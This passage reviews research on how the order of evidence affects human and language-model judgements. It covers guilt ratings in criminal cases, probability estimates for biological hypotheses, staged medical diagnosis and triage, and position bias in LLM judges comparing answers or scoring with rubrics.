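Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* tested whether judging guilt after each piece of evidence affects how much the order matters. In the first study, 159 people read a case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who judged guilt after every piece gave a mean final probability of guilt of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Those who judged only after each complete set showed no reliable order effect. A second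 study also found no reliable effect when 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole. People therefore seem to have given more weight to the later evidence only when they judged it piece by piece.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent. When people judged step by step, their probabilities stayed close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to their previous belief and their own estimates. The final probabilities still differed between orders, so the order may have changed how strong the evidence seemed rather than how people combined it. This matters in practice because procedures differ over who speaks last. A UK rule lets the defendant make final representations before the verdict, while in US federal trials the government gives the final rebuttal.

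Legal experience does not clearly protect against order effects. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training read summaries of six real Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last, and the size of this effect did not differ reliably between the groups. But with so few prosecutors and attorneys, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants read the summaries at home, so the researchers could not check that they read the parts in the given order, although a laboratory follow-up reproduced the effect.

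### Two GPT models on the same cases

Bessis and colleagues gave English translations of these six cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, OpenAI models from May 2024 and December 2025. Each trial used one case in one order. In half of the conditions, the model rated guilt once, after reading everything. In the other half, it also rated guilt after the first part, and that rating stayed in the conversation when the second part arrived. The model answered only with a number from 1 to 10. Each model completed 720 trials with the standard instructions, or about 30 for each combination of case, order and rating procedure. The table shows the mean final ratings alongside the human results from Wojciechowski and colleagues.

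| | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | +1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | +0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | +0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | +1.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all showed recency. Averaged over the two rating procedures, the difference between orders was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The newer model was much less sensitive to order, but its effect was still well beyond run-to-run noise. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 left the pattern almost unchanged. The average ratings for each condition correlated with the originals at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2.

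These shifts in ratings would change a verdict only if they crossed the threshold for conviction, as a move from 4.8 to 5.0 would if the threshold lay between those ratings. The case also affected the ratings far more than the order of evidence did. With only six cases, the averages may not hold for others.

#### The effect of rating guilt halfway through

For people, the early rating roughly doubled the order effect, from 0.84 to 1.77 points. It lowered the final rating when the exonerating part came last and raised it when the incriminating part came last. Wojciechowski and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics to describe how answering a question changes the state of mind the question is about. In this theory, someone who has just declared a suspect guilty moves further towards innocence on reading the exonerating part than they otherwise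 would. The result fits poorly with Qiao and Lagnado's, whose participants also rated guilt between the two sets of evidence in one condition but showed no recency effect. But Qiao and Lagnado used a single case and asked extra questions about the strength of the evidence.

Giving an early rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. GPT-5.2's final rating hardly changed in the first case and rose by 0.33 points in the second. This is closer to the human pattern, except that human ratings fell in the first case.

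Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may anchor on their own earlier answer, which could explain part of GPT-4o's result but not all of it. A high early rating after incriminating evidence should raise the final rating, and it did. But the final rating rose even more when the early rating followed exonerating evidence, although that early rating should be low and pull the final one down. Bessis and colleagues propose, but did not run, a control that asks an unrelated question halfway through. This would show whether the effect requires the model to judge guilt at that stage or only to answer a question. The issue also matters for staged medical consultations, in which a model may commit to a diagnosis before all the results are in.

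#### Three attempts to instruct the effect away

Bessis and colleagues then ran another 720 trials per model with each of three new system prompts, the general instructions that precede a case. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert. Another told it to take its time and reason carefully. The last also told it to be ready to justify its rating from specific elements of the case.

The order effect persisted in every version of the prompt. For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced it by 0.32 points, about a fifth, while the legal-expert and justification prompts made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased it by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it, while the legal-expert and careful-reasoning prompts made no reliable difference. None of the prompts reliably changed how an early rating affected GPT-4o's final rating.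 With the legal-expert and justification prompts, an early rating raised GPT-5.2's final rating by more than it did without them.

These prompts are a weak test of reasoning because the models had to reply with a number alone, even when told to prepare a justification. The researchers deliberately left out prompts that ask for written reasoning, since that reasoning might act like an intermediate rating. Their results therefore don't show how either model would rate the cases after writing out the evidence.

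The human and model results share a table, but they were collected under different conditions. The human participants read the cases in Polish, several in one booklet, while the models read them in English, one at a time, and were instructed to be a helpful assistant. The human data also came from an earlier experiment, so no one randomly assigned the same materials to people and models under the same conditions. The comparison supports the claim that the effect runs in the same direction in both groups, but it can't establish that GPT-4o is slightly more susceptible than a Polish judge. Results from two models made by one company are also weak evidence about models in general.

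### One finding among nine neutral ones

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had models read summaries of real biological experiments and estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true, for example that a particular drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. To test order, they placed one relevant, supporting result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral padding and always appeared in the same sequence.

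They then subtracted the average belief for the three later positions from the belief when the supporting result came first, so a positive number means primacy. The test used 768 hypotheses from three fields of biology. Qwen3 is an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Ibis0 models are versions of it that Igoe and colleagues trained further to give accurate probabilities.

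| Model | First position minus later positions (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, written reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, written reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

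Four models showed primacy, but all four derive from Qwen3. GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable effect, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to later positions. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, is modest and would move a probability of 50% to about 56%. As a rough comparison, GPT-4o's shift with a single rating is about 2.6 decibans if the 1–10 guilt scale is treated as a probability from 0 to 1.

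A single number comparing the first position with later ones can hide part of the pattern. In the Ibis0 model without written reasoning, evidence raised belief as much in the last position as in the first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no order effect.

The classifier, which produces its probability directly instead of writing it as text, made the most accurate forecasts of the seven models but also had the largest order effect. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-sol, but its probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%.

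### Why recency in one task and primacy in the other?

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of models. Bessis and colleagues found recency in two OpenAI models. Igoe and colleagues found primacy only in Qwen3 and its descendants. In their test, the newer OpenAI model and Claude Opus 5 showed no effect or slight recency. No one has yet reported results for the same model on both tasks, so the findings may conflict less than they seem to.

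The evidence also differs. The criminal cases present two opposing parts, while the biology test surrounds one strong result with neutral ones. In the belief-adjustment model, the recency gap is the product of the two items' strengths, so it is zero when one item is neutral. If language models behave similarly, contrast between the two parts could produce recency in the criminal cases but would have no effect in the biology test, where a separate, smaller advantage for the first position could then appear.

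An explanation based on position alone makes a different prediction. Suppose a model multiplies the log-odds of each item by a weight that depends only on its place. With incriminating evidence of strength g and exonerating evidence of strength h, moving the incriminating part from first to last changes the result by

(w_last − w_first)(g + h)

In the biology test, moving the supporting result from last to first changes the outcome by (w_first − w_last)g. A model that favours the last position should therefore show recency in both tasks, and one that favours the first should show primacy. If one model showed recency with opposed evidence but primacy with padding, at similar prompt lengths, that would be evidence against this account and for contrast.

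In another test, Igoe and colleagues came close to collecting the necessary data. They paired a supporting result with an artificial refuting result of equal size and presented the pair in both orders. To check whether the combined effect equalled the sum of the separate ones, they averaged the two orders. This removed the order effect from their measure, so the test neither supports nor rules out the contrast explanation.

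Bessis and colleagues note a limitation of their design: reversing the two parts of a case changes both their order and their distance from the rating question. They suggest adding filler text to separate the two effects. In the biology test, a result in position 10 was closest to the question but had less influence in some models than a result in position 1. This is some evidence that closeness to the question does not guarantee extra weight, at least for those models.

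Writers often put updates and conclusions last, which could also lead a model to give more weight to the final part of a criminal case. A numbered list of experiments gives a weaker cue that the last entry is the writer's considered view. Researchers could weaken the cue in the criminal cases by telling the model that the order is random or by putting the evidence in a table, but neither experiment tested this.

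The answer formats differ less than the words "verdict" and "probability" suggest. Bessis and colleagues also asked how probable it was that the defendant had committed the crime, but they required a whole number from 1 to 10. The answer format can affect the size of a shift. Jhang compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates. Asking for five changed the measured response to new information by between −13.7 and +0.5 percentage points, depending on the model and set-up. Jhang did not vary the order of evidence, so it remains unknown whether the answer format can turn a recency effect into a primacy effect.

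Written reasoning is the only explanation that has been tested directly. Igoe and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Ibis0, each with and without it. In both models, reasoning moved the balance towards later evidence by about 0.5 decibans, although the result for Qwen3 only just exceeded chance. This turned Ibis0's slight primacy into slight recency. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed recency in the criminal cases even though they replied with only a number, so a lack of written reasoning does not by itself lead to primacy.

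## What happens when evidence arrives in stages?

A user may tell a model about the camera in one message and about the colleague's key in the next. The facts are the same as in a single document, but the model can answer before the user mentions the key. That answer stays in the conversation and becomes part of the input for its next answer, which may be why an early guilt rating raised GPT-4o's final rating. If the model also chooses what to ask, its first impression can affect which facts it learns.

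When evidence arrives in stages, a model may answer before reading all of it, so the order can change the answer without changing how the model weighs evidence. A model that stops after five findings has read a different five in each order, and order should make no difference only when the evidence is the same. To test whether order affects belief, an experimenter has to compare judgements made after the model has read everything. Otherwise, any difference may come from how much the model read before answering. Most of the tests come from medicine, where clinicians routinely gather evidence step by step.

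### Emergency triage

Most emergency departments in the United States sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse first asks for the chief complaint, the main reason for the visit, and then collects vital signs and history. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models judge urgency better as this interview goes on. They used 425 conversations that language models generated from real patient records and 50 that two emergency clinicians wrote.

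Each model judged each conversation at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and the others after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. Every checkpoint was a fresh prompt with the conversation so far, so the model never saw its earlier answers. The researchers measured agreement with the true urgency level by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

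Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients with true level j whom the model places at level i, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The formula squares the distance, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing it with level 2.

The table shows kappa for the 425 generated conversations and for the structured patient records behind them.

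| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |

None of the models clearly improved with the later turns, and the two Qwen models got worse by more than chance would explain. Agreement was higher on the clinician-written conversations, between 0.48 and 0.63 at the last checkpoint, but no model's agreement changed reliably between the first checkpoint and the last.

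Staging does not cause the gap between the record and the whole conversation, because at the last checkpoint the model reads the entire conversation in one prompt. Something about the conversation itself, such as its form or what it leaves out, must make the task harder.

Three clinicians did much better than the six models in a separate test on 50 of the generated conversations, in which they could either commit to a level at each checkpoint or wait for more. The clinicians, who had between three months and two years of emergency experience and became co-authors of the paper, had kappas of 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, had a kappa of 0.295, and the two smallest were close to zero. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns, while most models committed at the second or third checkpoint. Early commitment can't explain most of the gap, though, because the models also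 did poorly when they had to judge whole conversations.

#### Is the chief complaint an anchor?

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. To find the influential part of the conversation, they deleted the first four turns, moved them to the end, shuffled all the turns in pairs, or deleted stretches from the first half of the later turns. Shuffling lowered kappa by 0.09 to 0.25 at the first checkpoint, where other material had replaced the complaint. Deleting stretches from the later turns mostly made little difference.

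The last checkpoint is the best test of order, because by then the shuffled and relocated versions contain everything in the original. The table shows the change in kappa at that checkpoint, with an asterisk where the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Turns shuffled | Complaint moved to the end | Complaint deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.025 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.022 |
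| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.016 | −0.034 | −0.089* |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.001 | +0.013 | −0.010 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | +0.018 | −0.026 | −0.062* |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | −0.016 | −0.020 | −0.040* |

If the complaint acted as an anchor because it came early, moving it to the end should have changed the results, but no model's agreement changed reliably. Shuffling, which often puts the complaint in the middle, made no reliable difference either, so it is less likely that the first and last positions just happen to be equally influential. The complaint's content seems to matter more in these conversations than its early position. Deleting the complaint lowered agreement by at most 0.09, as the models could often infer it from the remaining turns.

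Order may still have changed individual judgements in ways that cancel out in kappa, but Srirag and colleagues did not report how many labels changed. In the clinician-written conversations, shuffling lowered GPT-5.5's kappa by 0.089, with an interval from −0.189 to −0.004. Fifty conversations are too few to tell whether this is a real exception.

The later turns changed the models' predictions, mostly for the worse. For the four openly available models, the researchers calculated the surprisal of the true level, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that level. Between the first and last checkpoints, average surprisal on the generated conversations rose by 0.74 to 1.82, which corresponds to p falling to between about a half and a sixth of its earlier value. The models moved away from the right answer instead of staying fixed on a first impression, and their predictions clustered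 at levels 2 and 3 whatever the true level.

### The same findings in another order

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) let models decide when to make a diagnosis in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. They divided each of 1,050 published case reports into short findings, 25.6 on average, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses, and its choice was final. For every case, three other models had agreed on the earliest finding at which the evidence singled out the correct diagnosis, which was on average the 21st.

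The researchers then shuffled only the findings before that point. This changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model, meaning that the model either chose a different diagnosis or gave an answer in only one of the two orders.

Feng and colleagues did not subtract the noise floor from these percentages. It may be large, because a single early answer ends a case and the model has about twenty chances to give one. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, found that 9.1% of diagnoses changed between right and wrong when models diagnosed complete cases a second time at temperature zero. Feng and colleagues also compared repeating an old finding with adding irrelevant text. The model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither gives the model new evidence. Some of the changes after shuffling may therefore reflect general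 instability rather than the order of the evidence.

Much of the remaining effect could come from models answering too early. Qwen3-8B answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases, so in most pairs it had probably read different findings by the time it chose. Written reasoning made early answers more common in all seven models tested with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered too early in 24.6% of cases without reasoning and 97.3% with it, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

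To measure belief separately, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave each of the ten diagnoses once the evidence was sufficient. They could compare the two orders only when the model had waited for sufficient evidence in both. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 for completely different ones. The models' averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.044. Feng and colleagues call such beliefs similar and conclude that order affects how models act on evidence more than what they believe.

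That is plausible, but the beliefs were not identical. With only two possible diagnoses, a divergence of 0.009 corresponds to the leading one falling from 80% to about 68%, and 0.044 corresponds to it falling from 80% to about 52%. The averages could also come from many pairs with no change and a few with large changes. In the models with the largest divergences, order probably affected belief as well as stopping.

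### Early answers and laboratory results

Withholding the question until all the evidence has arrived is a cleaner way to isolate the effect of stopping early. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, split 1,035 medical exam cases into short messages. In one version, the model received the question and answer options first, and after each message it could wait, answer or change its answer. In the other, it received the same messages in the same order but got the question only at the end.

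The comparison also tests whether answering early makes a model's final answer less accurate. On cases from the MedQA exam collection, it made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini, whose final answers were right 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% when the question came last. Its first answers were right 76.5% of the time, and it corrected a wrong one in 20.0% of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.7%. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, did much worse after answering early, finishing at 32.4% compared with 57.0% when the question came last. Its first answers were right 31.8% of the time, and it changed only 8.4% of them.

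Fang and colleagues then varied when the laboratory results appeared in ten-turn cases, putting them at turn 2, turn 5 or turn 10, with the question first. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. The turn 2 figure was 88.0% for diseases whose diagnosis depends heavily on laboratory tests and 45.5% for others.

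The contrast exaggerates the influence of laboratory results because, by turn 5 or turn 10, the model had already answered many cases and could no longer give a first answer to them. A fairer comparison would count only the cases the model had not yet answered when the results arrived. The sample also seems small, since the three percentages match 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36.

The placement of laboratory results affected when GPT-5-mini answered much more than how accurately it answered. Across all 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, its first answers were right 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. When the question came last, so that no model could stop early, moving the results changed accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points in any of the four models tested. This is the experiment's best evidence that the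 order of the results had little effect on the diagnosis itself.

Fang and colleagues recommend saving laboratory results for later turns to prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%, but that figure matches the effect of when the question was asked. With late results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.4% of the time when the question came last, and 69.1% of the time on its first answer when the question came first. With the question first, Claude's final answers were less accurate with late results (71.1%) than with early ones (80.9%), partly because it more often failed to answer at all.

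### The most useful fact first or last

Ling's experiment shows how easily the timing of information can be mistaken for an effect of order on belief. For each of 100 cases, DeepSeek V3.2 read all the available facts, without being told the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful. Ling then presented those six from most to least useful or in reverse, and asked for a new diagnosis after each one. Average accuracy was 70.3% when the most useful fact came first and 44.3% when it came last.

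These are averages over six diagnoses, and only the sixth is based on the same facts in both orders. At the first diagnosis, the model has read either the most useful of the six facts or the least useful. An average gap of about 31 points over the first five diagnoses would produce the overall difference of 26 points, even if both orders were equally accurate at the sixth. The result mainly reflects how soon the model receives a useful fact, as Ling also interprets it.

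A second experiment tests more directly whether a late fact can still change a diagnosis. Ling took cases that the model was getting wrong and added the highest-ranked fact it had missed. This corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case. There was no clear difference between adding the fact after one request for information and after twelve. Only 33 cases allowed a like-for-like comparison, so early facts may still have a moderate advantage, but late evidence could clearly still change the model's diagnosis. Each diagnosis again came from a fresh prompt that didn't include the previous ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether stating a diagnosis makes a model less likely to change it.

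### Questions that follow the opening

One of Ling's patients was a 22-year-old man with a painful, swollen ring finger. The model first diagnosed a skin infection and then an infected joint. Its six requests for information included blood markers of inflammation and whether he had a fever, both relevant to an infection. He had actually torn a tendon. When the model was told that he had been pulling on someone's jersey and could no longer bend the end of the finger, it made the right diagnosis. Its last request had covered injury as well as fever, but the program that matched requests to facts returned nothing, so the simulated interview was partly responsible for the error.

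Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, systematically tested the influence of the opening. They created patients with two equally severe conditions and had GPT-5.6 interview each patient twice, once with an opening that described symptoms of the first condition and once with symptoms of the second. GPT-5.6 identified the condition in the opening about twice as often as the other one. Because each condition had a turn in the opening, this gap can't be explained by one being easier to diagnose. The model's questions tended to stay with the condition the opening suggested, and its most common final answer named only that condition, although it was instructed in the prompt not to stop at one.

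This result is closer to anchoring in the strict sense than the triage result, because swapping the opening changed which condition the model found. But the two interviews may have produced different evidence, so the opening may have changed how the model weighed the findings, or only which findings it collected.

In another set of interviews, Kesmen and colleagues kept the patient and the first symptom fixed and varied the next two symptoms. GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases when those two symptoms fitted both conditions, compared with 37% when they fitted only the first. It named both conditions in 32% of cases, compared with 27%.

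When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue for up to twenty questions with patients who had two conditions, it still had an average of only 1.3 correct diagnoses, and the extra questions mostly led it to add wrong ones. This suggests that stopping too soon was not the main problem. The choice of questions was at most part of the problem, because in the main benchmark GPT-5.6 named exactly the right pair in only 10% of two-condition cases when it received the full record at the start, compared with 6% when it had to ask for the evidence. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, identified the complete set of conditions at least 79% of the time from the same kind of record.

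## Does the order of answers, score levels or criteria change ratings?

When a judge model compares two answers, reversing their order changes its verdict in about 2% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the model and on how close the answers are in quality. Changing the order of score levels or criteria in a scoring guide also shifts ratings. In very long lists, models tend to pick candidates near the top.

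### Swapping two answers

In a swap test, the model compares the same two answers twice, once in each order. If it picks the answer shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, the swap reversed its verdict. The direction of the reversals shows which position the model favours.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 17 judges at temperature zero, mostly with built-in reasoning switched off or limited. They used MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons of replies to open-ended prompts, and JudgeBench, which has 350 comparisons with objectively correct verdicts. They also ran each comparison three to five times in the same order. Two identical runs disagree at most twice as often as a single run departs from the majority verdict. The table shows this upper limit beside the flip rate for eight of the judges.

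| Judge | MT-Bench: rerun (at most) | MT-Bench: swap | JudgeBench: rerun (at most) | JudgeBench: swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6% | 8.8% | 12.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6% | 7.7% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
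| GPT-4o-mini | 5.0% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0% | 18.9% | 2.6% | 36.7% |

Swapping the order of the answers changed few verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps no more than rerunning the same prompt would. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when rerun on the same prompt, but swapping the answers reversed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

With MiniMax M2.7 as the judge on MT-Bench, the answer shown first won within 2 percentage points of 50% of the time. Swapping the two answers still changed 18.1% of the verdicts, compared with at most 11.4% between identical runs. The win rate stayed near 50% because changes that favoured the first answer largely cancelled out those that favoured the second.

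Such cancelling could also affect one of the best results for a recent model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), GPT-5.2 ranked five answers at a time, shown in a new random order for each of 15,000 rankings. If order had no effect, the answer in each position would come top 20% of the time. The actual figures ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. This rules out a strong general preference for any position, but does not show how often a new order changed the ranking of a particular set of answers.

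#### The favoured place changes with the task

In Brocai and Becker (2026), *Pair Difficulty Matters*, GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for ease of reading and student essays for quality. Among the pairs where swapping the order changed its choice, it favoured the first text in 97% of the reading comparisons but only 3% of the essay comparisons. Both Ministral models also switched from favouring the first text in the reading comparisons to favouring the second in the essay comparisons.

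*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the Jev model favoured the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in one political science study and showed almost no lean in another. Swapping the order of the statements changed the winner at similar rates in the two studies, 8.8% and 8.5%, while rerunning identical comparisons changed only 1.4% of the winners.

A model that looks almost neutral on one task can have a strong preference for one position on another. Claude Haiku 4.5's first-answer win rate on MT-Bench was only 4 points from even. But when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders only once.

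### How close the answers are in quality

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking, gives each answer a strength θ and treats the probability of preferring answer i to answer j as σ(Δ), where Δ = θᵢ − θⱼ. A preference for one position adds to or subtracts from Δ. Like the push in Huang's formula for yes/no answers, this preference has the most effect when the choice is close, so swapping two answers should mainly reverse the verdict when they are similar in quality.

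Brocai and Becker tested this pattern on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading. Six small models judged pairs of these texts in both orders. The table shows the flip rates for all pairs, for the quarter with the smallest gap in the teachers' ratings and for the quarter with the largest. The last column shows the correlation between the ranking built from each model's verdicts and the teachers' ranking.

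| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Widest quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 28% | 10% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 34% | 4% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21% | 30% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 16% | 27% | 3% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 91% | 54% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 43% | 4% | 0.83 |

Larger models also judge less consistently across answer orders when the comparisons are harder. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built an easy set of comparisons from the answers of six models of very different ability, and a hard set from six answers by a single model. After the answers were swapped, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were inconsistent in 7% of the easy comparisons and 25% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat's in 14% and 44%. These rates include chance variation and cases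 where a model declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

Human annotators were inconsistent in 14.5% of the easy comparisons and 33.2% of the hard ones. Different annotators judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people. Gemini's lower rates therefore don't show that it is less sensitive to order than a person.

Judges give some pairs of answers nearly the same score when they rate each answer alone. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each, with the answers in random order. The judges' separate scores for the two answers differed by an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. In direct comparisons, 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. Because the order changed from run to run, this figure combines order effects with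 chance.

Length may add to the difficulty. In Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, judges compared pieces of creative writing averaging about 3,500 tokens, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human preference 51% of the time. A judge that always chose the first piece would agree exactly half of the time, and one that guessed randomly would agree about as often, so the result is compatible with a strong position bias but does not establish one.

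#### When a reversed verdict matters

Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by the gap in strength between the answers, so reversing a near-tie hardly changes the evidence about which answer is stronger. Gemma-3-4B reversed 78% of its verdicts on the school texts, but its ranking matched the teachers' almost as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which reversed 22%. Across both sets of texts, a judge's consistency on the pairs with the widest gaps correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking. Its consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which could be chance with only 12 data points.

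The argument holds for a ranking built from many comparisons, each run in both orders. It applies less well when a judge compares two pieces of work of nearly equal quality only once, because the order may then decide the result. Developers who use a judge to pick the best of several drafts by one model face a similar problem, since such drafts tend to be close in quality.

### Score levels in a rubric

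A judge that scores a single answer with a rubric can still favour a score level because of its position in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues gave six openly available judges a five-level rubric in ten rotated orders. If order had no effect, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time, however generous or harsh its scores were.

The researchers used 576 ratings of stories (the HANNA dataset), 1,600 ratings of news summaries (SummEval), and 320 replies to prompts from each of MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench. The table shows how often each judge chose the score level listed first and the one listed last.

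| Judge | HANNA: first / last | SummEval: first / last | MT-Bench: first / last | Vicuna: first / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% / 18.9% | 27.8% / 16.8% | 23.2% / 17.5% | 26.4% / 16.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% / 20.6% | 20.3% / 21.1% | 19.3% / 20.1% | 20.4% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% / 21.2% | 20.9% / 23.7% | 19.9% / 20.5% | 20.7% / 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% / 24.3% | 18.4% / 22.9% | 17.4% / 22.8% | 19.2% / 21.7% |
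| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% / 24.9% | 21.6% / 24.3% | 20.3% / 21.3% | 23.1% / 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% / 29.3% | 11.5% / 31.4% | 18.9% / 26.2% | 20.6% / 25.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the score level listed first on all four datasets, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the one listed last. GPT-OSS-120B showed little preference on any of them. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias depends on the model, not the rubric's layout. Most of the results fit this, but Gemma-3-12B favoured the last level on three datasets and the first on Vicuna-Bench, so the material being judged probably matters too. Writing the levels as continuous prose instead of a list made the bias about 20% stronger, which is evidence against the list format being the cause.

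The bias was weakest with three or five score levels for five of the six judges, and Gemma-3-27B's bias nearly doubled when the rubric went from five levels to nine.

#### How many orders are enough?

Averaging a judge's scores over the ten orders brought them closer to human ratings than averaging ten readings of the standard order. The improvement was clear in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for strongly biased judges, and the correlation with human ratings rose by at most 0.083. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the gain that ten orders gave over a single reading, and five orders gave 87%. Repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8%, so nearly all of the benefit came from varying the order. Random orders worked about as well as the rotated ones.

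The top-ranked response can change on many prompts even when the average bias is small. Ranking four candidates by their average scores over the ten orders, rather than over ten readings of the standard order, changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which hardly favoured any position, the top response differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

Some of the changes may come from splitting ties rather than from clear winners losing their place. At temperature zero, a judge that scores responses ten times with an unchanged rubric gives nearly the same whole number each time, so two of the four responses can easily share the top score. Averaging over ten orders usually separates them.

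### Several criteria in one prompt

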